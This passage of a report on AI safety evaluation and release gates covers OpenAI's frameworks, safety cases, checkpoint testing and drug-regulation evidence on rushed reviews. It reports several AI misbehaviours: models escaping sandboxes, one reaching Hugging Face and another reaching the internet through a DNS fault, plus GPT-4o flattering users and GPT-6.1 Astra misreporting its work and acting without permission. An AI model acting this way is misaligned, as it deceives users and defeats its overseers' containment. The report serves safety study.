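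Experts could also study a few cleared versions to check the screen, but planted flaws would reveal a weak screen much sooner. In the example, only about 1 in 172 cleared versions is dangerous, so ten such studies would have about a 6% chance of including a dangerous one.

### Scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out a staged gate of this kind. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, it defines a High threshold for skills that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical threshold for skills that create a new kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

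OpenAI first runs *scalable evaluations* on every model the framework covers. These are automated tests of skills that serve as proxies for a dangerous capability. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest the model may have reached High or Critical. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may clear the model without further testing. It can also decide that the model has crossed a threshold and needs safeguards, or ask for a *deep dive*, the expert stage, which can include attacks by human specialists, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations.

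OpenAI says it split its tests this way because better models now arrive more often. It wants scalable evaluations that can keep up, and periodic deep dives to confirm that those evaluations give the right answer. The framework does not specify how often the deep dives should happen or how many dangerous models the scalable evaluations are allowed to miss, so outsiders cannot work out how many misses to expect.

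OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet European and Californian rules, keeps the two stages and states more clearly that a high score on some tests does not prove a model has a dangerous skill, though a low score can help rule it out. OpenAI says that, as a precaution, it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. This saves time without adding false passes, because the developer can start on safeguards before the experts have finished. If the experts later find the model harmless, the developer will have added some unnecessary safeguards.

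OpenAI took this approach with Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessment, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking skills in the model. OpenAI immediately expanded testing and slowed the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, more than three weeks after these precautions began.

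By then, the automated tests had reached their limit. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. The evidence closest to the Critical threshold came from the experts' assessments, in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it.

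### What triggers a new assessment

After an update, the developer has to decide whether the old results still apply. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects the rules that companies had published by December 2025, and the table lists the main ones.

| Developer | Change that prompts a new assessment | Fixed interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model | Six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation |
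| OpenAI | New frontier model, much stronger agent, new conditions of use, or an unexpectedly large gain | None listed |
| Google DeepMind | Meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance | None listed |
| Microsoft | Stages of training and release | At least every six months |
| Amazon | Major update that could meaningfully improve capabilities | None listed |
| Naver | Sixfold rise in performance | Three months |

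Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods. A developer knows it early and can plan around it. But OpenAI's framework notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training, so a model may gain a dangerous skill before it reaches the compute level that triggers new tests. A trigger based on test scores is tied more directly to the risk, although words like "meaningful" and "material" leave the company to decide whether it has been met.

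The baseline matters as much as the trigger, because a model can change a great deal without a new assessment if the developer compares each version only with the one before. Suppose each update multiplies effective compute by 1.3. No single update comes near the fourfold increase that would trigger a new assessment. Anthropic's rule compares each version with the last model that had a full assessment, so the sixth update, at 4.8 times the baseline, triggers a new one.

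Giving a model new tools can also make old test results obsolete, even if the model isn't retrained. OpenAI's list of relevant changes includes letting customers fine-tune a model, publishing its weights and adding significant features. The Frontier Model Forum advises a separate assessment when a model gains a new kind of ability that might help an attacker, even if its general scores are unremarkable. Letting a model process more text at once may not require new tests if attackers could already do the same things by other means.

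Retesting at fixed intervals accounts for the better prompts and scaffolding that users find after release. OpenAI calls any single attempt at elicitation a lower bound for this reason. The Forum suggests giving results an expiry date, which a team can calculate from the safety margin. If experts set the danger level at 60 points, the model scores 50, and better techniques have been adding 2 points a month, the result is valid for at most five months. If the team retests every six months, the model would need to score below 48 to pass. This assumes steady progress, so a cautious team would retest sooner if newer models' scores began to rise faster.

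Some changes, by contrast, need little testing. OpenAI's framework ordinarily requires no extra safety measures when the company shrinks or fine-tunes a model that was below the High threshold, unless there is reason to expect a large gain in capability. This rule is reasonable for capabilities but weaker for tendencies, since a small amount of fine-tuning could make a model more deceptive without making it more skilled. Most of the triggers in the table have the same gap, so a quick test of behaviour should follow every update, including those that leave capability scores unchanged.

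Regulators use both kinds of trigger. The EU code asks for light automated tests at points the developer defines by time, compute, stage of development or access to tools. The developer must do a full assessment if something has materially undermined the case that the risk is acceptable, and must update its report on its most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI has adopted that interval for reviewing its reports, and will revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations add risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model.

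### Safety cases with separate parts

A retest trigger shows when to test again, but not which tests to repeat. A safety case can help identify those tests. It is a structured argument, used in aviation and nuclear power, that breaks the claim "this system is safe enough" into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The table gives an invented example for an AI agent.

| Claim | Evidence | Changes that reopen the claim |
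|---|---|---|
| The model cannot guide a novice through making a pathogen | Biology tests and expert study | More training, new tools, better elicitation |
| A filter blocks harmful requests | Attempts to get past it | A new filter or a new method of attack |
| The agent's workspace has no route to the internet | Security tests | A network change, or a model with better hacking skills |
| A monitor detects attempts to break out | Planted attempts | A new monitor, or a model that reasons without writing it down |

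If the developer changes only the filter, it can keep the biology results and repeat the tests in the second row. OpenAI expects this sort of saving in its 2025 framework, since the same safeguards can protect many models and most releases should need few new ones. Under its 2026 framework, the company also records the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its justification, which correspond to the last column.

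Treating the rows as independent is dangerous, because a network that contained the old model may not contain a new one that is better at hacking, even if the network's configuration hasn't changed. The developer therefore has to record which claims depend on the model's abilities and re-examine them whenever those abilities grow. After a large jump in capability, that could mean re-examining most of the case, and the saving would be small.

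In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It called full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than an aircraft's. By November it was using them, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now reviews safety before research, before internal use and before public release, and admits that this slows its releases.

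### Testing during training

Evaluators can check many of the claims in a safety case before the model is finished by testing checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers save at intervals during training. Microsoft's policy calls for tests that take few resources during the first stage of training, after it and again before release. Under Meta's policy, testing begins with a first checkpoint and becomes more thorough if that checkpoint performs well enough.

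Starting evaluations on a checkpoint while training continues leaves less work to do just before release. In the earlier example of a 20-day gate, a team that did the set-up, test-building and elicitation this way would have only 13 days of work left after the final model arrived. The total work may rise, because the team has to adjust its prompts to the final model and may test several checkpoints. But the team gets time to repair faulty tests, and the developer learns of problems while it can still change the training.

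Some harms can also happen before release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model that acts on its own may do something unexpected even in a controlled setting, and during training a spy could steal the weights of a model with dangerous skills. A check at public release comes too late to prevent either. OpenAI saw one such problem when a new model was working on a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. OpenAI says it uses what it learns from limited internal use to strengthen its evaluations before giving more people access.

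The objection to testing a checkpoint is that the public will use a different model. Later training can add skills, and evaluators may learn little from running a benchmark on a model that has not yet been trained to follow instructions. Some developers have tried testing a late checkpoint in depth and then using automated scores to confirm that the final model has changed little. In April 2025, the Forum judged that these techniques were not yet reliable.

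The objection applies mostly to reassuring results. If a checkpoint can already break into a protected network, the developer has reason to tighten security for the rest of the run, whatever the final model can do. But if the checkpoint fails, the final model may still succeed. Evaluators can therefore use early tests to warn of danger and to prepare, but they need to run new tests on the final model before they can pass it.

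Outside testers have begun to work this way too. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire checkpoints, training data and access to staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning. Apollo, which had three days with GPT-6 Astra before release, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months.

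Apollo's task resembles a small safety case. It will assess four claims about subversion (a model secretly working against its developer): that training did not reward it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence for the first claim is mainly in the training records, which a tester with a few days' access to a finished model would not see.

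In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the arrangement but objects that it falls short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

### Containment and OpenAI's August 2026 pause

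Testing models earlier and testing every version means running models whose abilities nobody yet knows. Good elicitation adds to the risk because it can make the model in a hacking test more dangerous than the version customers will use. Even the simplest screening test therefore needs a sandbox that can contain the most capable version testers might run.

In July 2026, agents taking a hacking evaluation escaped OpenAI's sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's later tests suggested that the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the break-in. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked each type of work separately before letting it resume.

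On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never paused development over safety before. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. The other reason it gave was Astra's possible Critical rating. The two reasons are hard to separate, since both showed that OpenAI's containment was no longer adequate for its models.

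The delay affected safety work as well as training. Many Astra tests and training runs had to wait for engineers to move them to more isolated systems, although OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. The new monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. On a fixed computing budget, tests that took six days would take 7.2. A developer that doesn't allow for this when planning a gate will run short of time at the end, when the temptation to cut tests is strongest.

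OpenAI used the incident to create a new test. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had gone wrong and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but the test cannot replace a secure sandbox because a model might recognise that it is being tested.

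The stricter isolation failed within weeks. On 20 September a model in training used a configuration fault in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to gain limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This showed that an assumption in OpenAI's safety case was false, so the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until it had revalidated the assumption (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). This second pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

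## Evidence on whether faster reviews miss more dangers

A team can estimate many of the errors that a time-saving method adds, such as the violations a judge overlooks or the items a short test leaves out. It is harder to tell whether a faster gate gives more false passes overall. A fair test would have a slow process and a fast one assess the same models against the same safety claims, then compare how often each gives a false pass. There seems to be no published study that does this for AI release gates. The available evidence comes from a few known release decisions and from drug regulation, where researchers have hundreds of approvals to study.

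### Why the question is hard to answer for AI

Researchers can't count false passes without knowing which models were dangerous. A released model that causes no known harm for six months may be safe, or its flaw may not have appeared yet, and by then a newer model has often replaced it. If a review blocks a model's release, the public never uses it, so outsiders can't check whether blocking it was necessary. Developers also keep many of their test results secret.

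Gates have become faster both because software can now run tests overnight and because teams hurry when a rival is about to release a model, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. Suppose a gate took four weeks by hand in 2024 and takes one week with automated tools in 2026. If the later gate produces more false passes, the cause could be the shorter schedule, the tools or the models, which are now more capable and better at recognising tests.

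Faster testing can also increase the number of dangerous models that pass review, even if the review is just as accurate. Suppose a company tests ten candidate models a year, one in ten is dangerous, and the review catches 90% of the dangerous ones. On average, 0.1 dangerous models pass each year. If faster tests let the company review 20 candidates a year, the average rises to 0.2. The review would have to catch 95% of dangerous models to bring the average back to 0.1.

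### Two release decisions at OpenAI

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated tests had generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, also seemed to like it. Some of the staff who try out each new model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could confirm this. It released the update on the basis of the automated tests and the A/B test.

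By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The release review's main fault was in what it measured. The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, while OpenAI used tests of deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. The A/B test was misleading because users can prefer a model that agrees with them. OpenAI had also tested many of the training changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

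OpenAI doesn't attribute the sycophancy problem to a lack of time. Another month of the same tests would probably have changed nothing, although the uneasy testers might have used the time to work out what was wrong. A ready-made sycophancy test might have revealed the problem in an afternoon. The case is therefore weak evidence about the effects of speed, but good evidence that a release review can fail when favourable scores outweigh people's doubts. OpenAI later promised to let such doubts block a release, along with deception and other bad behaviour by the model.

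Seventeen months later, OpenAI did stop a model because of its behaviour. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short because it wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and because it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was less likely than its predecessor to give up when a task became difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits.

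Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the release had been days or weeks away, and that OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched products. A safety review that stops a model at that point can evidently withstand some commercial pressure. But OpenAI did not say how long the tests took or how many were automated, so the case doesn't show whether a slower review would have done better or worse.

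It also provides little evidence about the models that passed. OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. The AI Security Institute had found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Requiring a new model to be no worse than its predecessor is a weak standard if the predecessor should not have passed its own review.

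Single cases like these can prove that a kind of error is possible, or that a safety review sometimes works. They can't give an error rate, because the public learns only about the missed dangers that somebody notices and the blocked releases that a company discloses. Users could see the flattery in GPT-4o, but a model that secretly sabotaged one programming task in 100,000 could be replaced by its successor before anyone noticed, and the missed danger would never be counted.

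### Drugs that pass just before a deadline

Drug regulators also decide whether a product is safe enough to release, and they have kept records of their decisions for decades. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return promises prompt decisions. By 2008 it aimed to decide on 90% of new applications within ten months.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted how many later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, a prominent warning about serious risks. Their initial figures were 14% for the near-deadline drugs and 3% for the others. The near-deadline drugs included the painkiller Vioxx, which left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes,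 according to CTV News. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, replied that the agency doesn't approve a drug until it is ready and can always refuse.

The FDA also found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's records were missing many too. He published his raw data. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved soon before their deadlines had severe problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others (KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*).

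Those percentages correspond to about 13 and 11 drugs. The correction cut the ratio between the two groups from nearly five to about three, and a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the new ratio of roughly 1.4 to 6.5. The link remained, but with so few cases, its size depends heavily on how researchers classify a handful of drugs.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that decisions pile up before deadlines and again linked time limits to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed that analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), a team of FDA officials, then studied 219 drugs using an internal FDA database. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* reported no association between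 review timing and later boxed warnings or withdrawals.

The FDA officials' finding is real counter-evidence, but they were assessing their own agency, and 30 new boxed warnings and 11 withdrawals are too few to rule out a moderate effect. They also found that drugs with a priority review, which lasts six months instead of ten, were 3.5 times as likely to receive a later boxed warning. *FDA Officials* (Mezher, 2017) reports that priority drugs treat more serious conditions, so doctors accept more risk from them. The higher rate of warnings therefore doesn't show that the shorter reviews were careless.

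A similar problem affects the comparison between drugs decided near the deadline and others. Regulators take longer over difficult drugs, so these are more likely to be undecided when the deadline approaches. Such drugs might cause more harm later even if regulators had not rushed.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) largely avoids this problem by looking at when in the year drugs were approved. Across the US, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of approvals came in December, more than twice the share of an average month. US approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and approvals in Asian countries rose in the week before Lunar New Year. None of these dates was an official deadline. The most likely explanation is that regulators wanted to finish pending work before a holiday or the end of the year.

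December approvals had about 20% more reported adverse effects than other approvals for the same disease in the same year. The estimate is statistically significant for the EU but falls just short of significance for the US. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that December drugs were more novel or that companies had timed risky applications to come due then. They conclude that rushed review is the best explanation. Their study is the most persuasive of the group, although it relies on voluntary reports, which can miss harms or attribute them to the wrong drug.

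### Deadlines, extra staff and better tools

Short reviews and rushed ones can have opposite results. A study of 222 drugs and biological medicines by Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), summarised by katheride in *Hot Topics*, found that products approved near the deadline had a rate of later safety problems 1.9 times that of others. Products reviewed in less than 200 days had 0.46 times the rate of those with longer reviews. Easy cases probably finish early, so this doesn't prove that quick reviews make drugs safer, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that short reviews are dangerous in themselves.

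The 1992 law introduced both fees and deadlines for the FDA's drug reviews. The fees paid for more of the FDA's work, and by 2008 they covered about half of the $680 million it spent on reviewing new drugs. Extra staff funded by the fees can do the same work in fewer months, but pressure to meet a deadline can make the same staff do less of it. Comparing drug safety before and after 1992 would mix these two effects. Comparing drugs approved at different times under the same rules comes closer to isolating the effect of the deadlines.

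Automated tools at an AI company resemble the extra staff in drug review, and a planned launch date resembles the deadline. The drug studies therefore provide evidence about launch dates, but almost none about whether auditor models, judges or shorter tests cause false passes.

Even for launch dates, the comparison with AI is imperfect. FDA reviewers read the results of trials that companies have already finished, so a deadline shortens only the reading and deciding, not the human trials, which typically last five to ten years. At an AI company, an early launch date can shorten the tests as well, which could do more damage. AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which drugs cannot do. However, a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it in about a day, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update.

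Cohen and colleagues suggest that rushed regulators approve more drugs, rather than reject more, because everyone can see an approval immediately, while its harms may take years to appear. In Downing and colleagues' study, the median time from approval to the first safety problem was 4.2 years. This mechanism should carry over well to AI companies, which have an even stronger incentive to approve models because they earn money from them.

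### How speed could raise or lower assurance

One argument for faster reviews is that people learn of problems sooner. When a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet on 20 September 2026, a monitor flagged this after 15 minutes, according to Mint. The training run stopped about two and a half hours later, so most of the delay came after the alert. A periodic manual review could have taken days to find the same behaviour.

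Tests that are quick to build also make wider coverage practical. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in April 2025, but later that year Bloom's suite for delusional sycophancy took only days to build. Automation can also save experts' time. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, it let one person finish the search for saboteurs in two hours.

How much frequent testing helps depends on why a test misses a flaw. Suppose a thorough monthly test catches 90% of serious flaws and a quick weekly test catches 60%. If the weekly tests miss flaws at random and independently of each other, four of them together catch 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%. If the quick test misses a flaw because it never examines that kind of behaviour, four tests still catch only 60%.

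The argument against faster reviews is that they leave less spare time for further work, such as the new methods and repeat tests that Charnock and colleagues say a short window rules out. A tight schedule also gives people who disagree with the results little chance to gather evidence. The GPT-4o testers, for example, had only an impression to set against a page of good scores.

The drug data indirectly support the worry that companies will use the time saved to release models earlier. December approvals were most troublesome in years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in that month, and a nine-percentage-point rise in that share was associated with about 10% more reported adverse effects per drug. If faster tools lead a company to send more models to the same few decision-makers, each model may get less of their attention, even though every automated test still runs in full.

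Current evidence gives more reason to worry about fixed launch dates than about automation. The evidence on launch dates comes from decisions with real consequences, though in another industry, while that on automation comes from small experiments, where automation worked best when an expert still read the results. A developer that automated its tests but kept its old schedule would gain most of the advantages and avoid most of the risks, but competition makes this combination the hardest to sustain.

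### An experiment with planted dangers

A randomised experiment could measure the effects of deadlines and tools separately. Researchers would train a set of models with known dangers, some of them well hidden, and add harmless models that look similar. They need the harmless ones because a team that rejected everything would never make a false pass. Teams would not know how many of the models were dangerous. Each team would have to decide whether to pass its model, under one of four conditions chosen at random:

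| | Four weeks | One week |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests built by hand** | The traditional slow gate | Testing cut short by competition |
| **Automated tests** | Time saved goes into more testing | Time saved goes into an earlier release |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of the deadline, and comparing the rows the effect of the tools. Comparing the bottom right cell with the top left would show whether a fast automated gate produces more false passes than a slow manual one.

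Such a study has to be large. If slow teams wrongly pass 10% of the dangerous models and fast teams pass 20%, researchers need about 200 reviews of dangerous models at each speed to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could get these from 100 dangerous models, each reviewed once under each of the four conditions, by a different team each time. Adding 100 harmless models would bring the total to 800 reviews. At an average of two and a half weeks per review, these would take a single team nearly 40 years. Reviewing AuditBench's 56 models once at each speed would reliably detect a difference only if the error rate at least roughly tripled, and those models share just 14 hidden behaviours.

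The pressure would have to be realistic too. Researchers could give each team a bonus for passing a model on time and, months later, a larger penalty if the model turned out to be dangerous, as in real life. They would also have to keep dangerous models rare in some batches, because people who expect to find a flaw in every second model search harder than people who have passed the last 20. The result would apply only to dangers that researchers know how to plant.

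An easier check would use real releases. Cohen and colleagues propose a "holding tank" in which drugs approved in a busy period get a second review before the approval becomes final. Similarly, an AI developer could have a second team, which has not seen the first team's results, spend another four weeks testing each model that passes its safety review. Each serious danger that only the second team found would show that the faster process had wrongly passed the model. This check would miss any danger that both teams overlooked, and without random assignment it couldn't separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the tools. But it needs only one extra team per release, and the developer could still act on the second team's findings if it waited for them before releasing the model widely.
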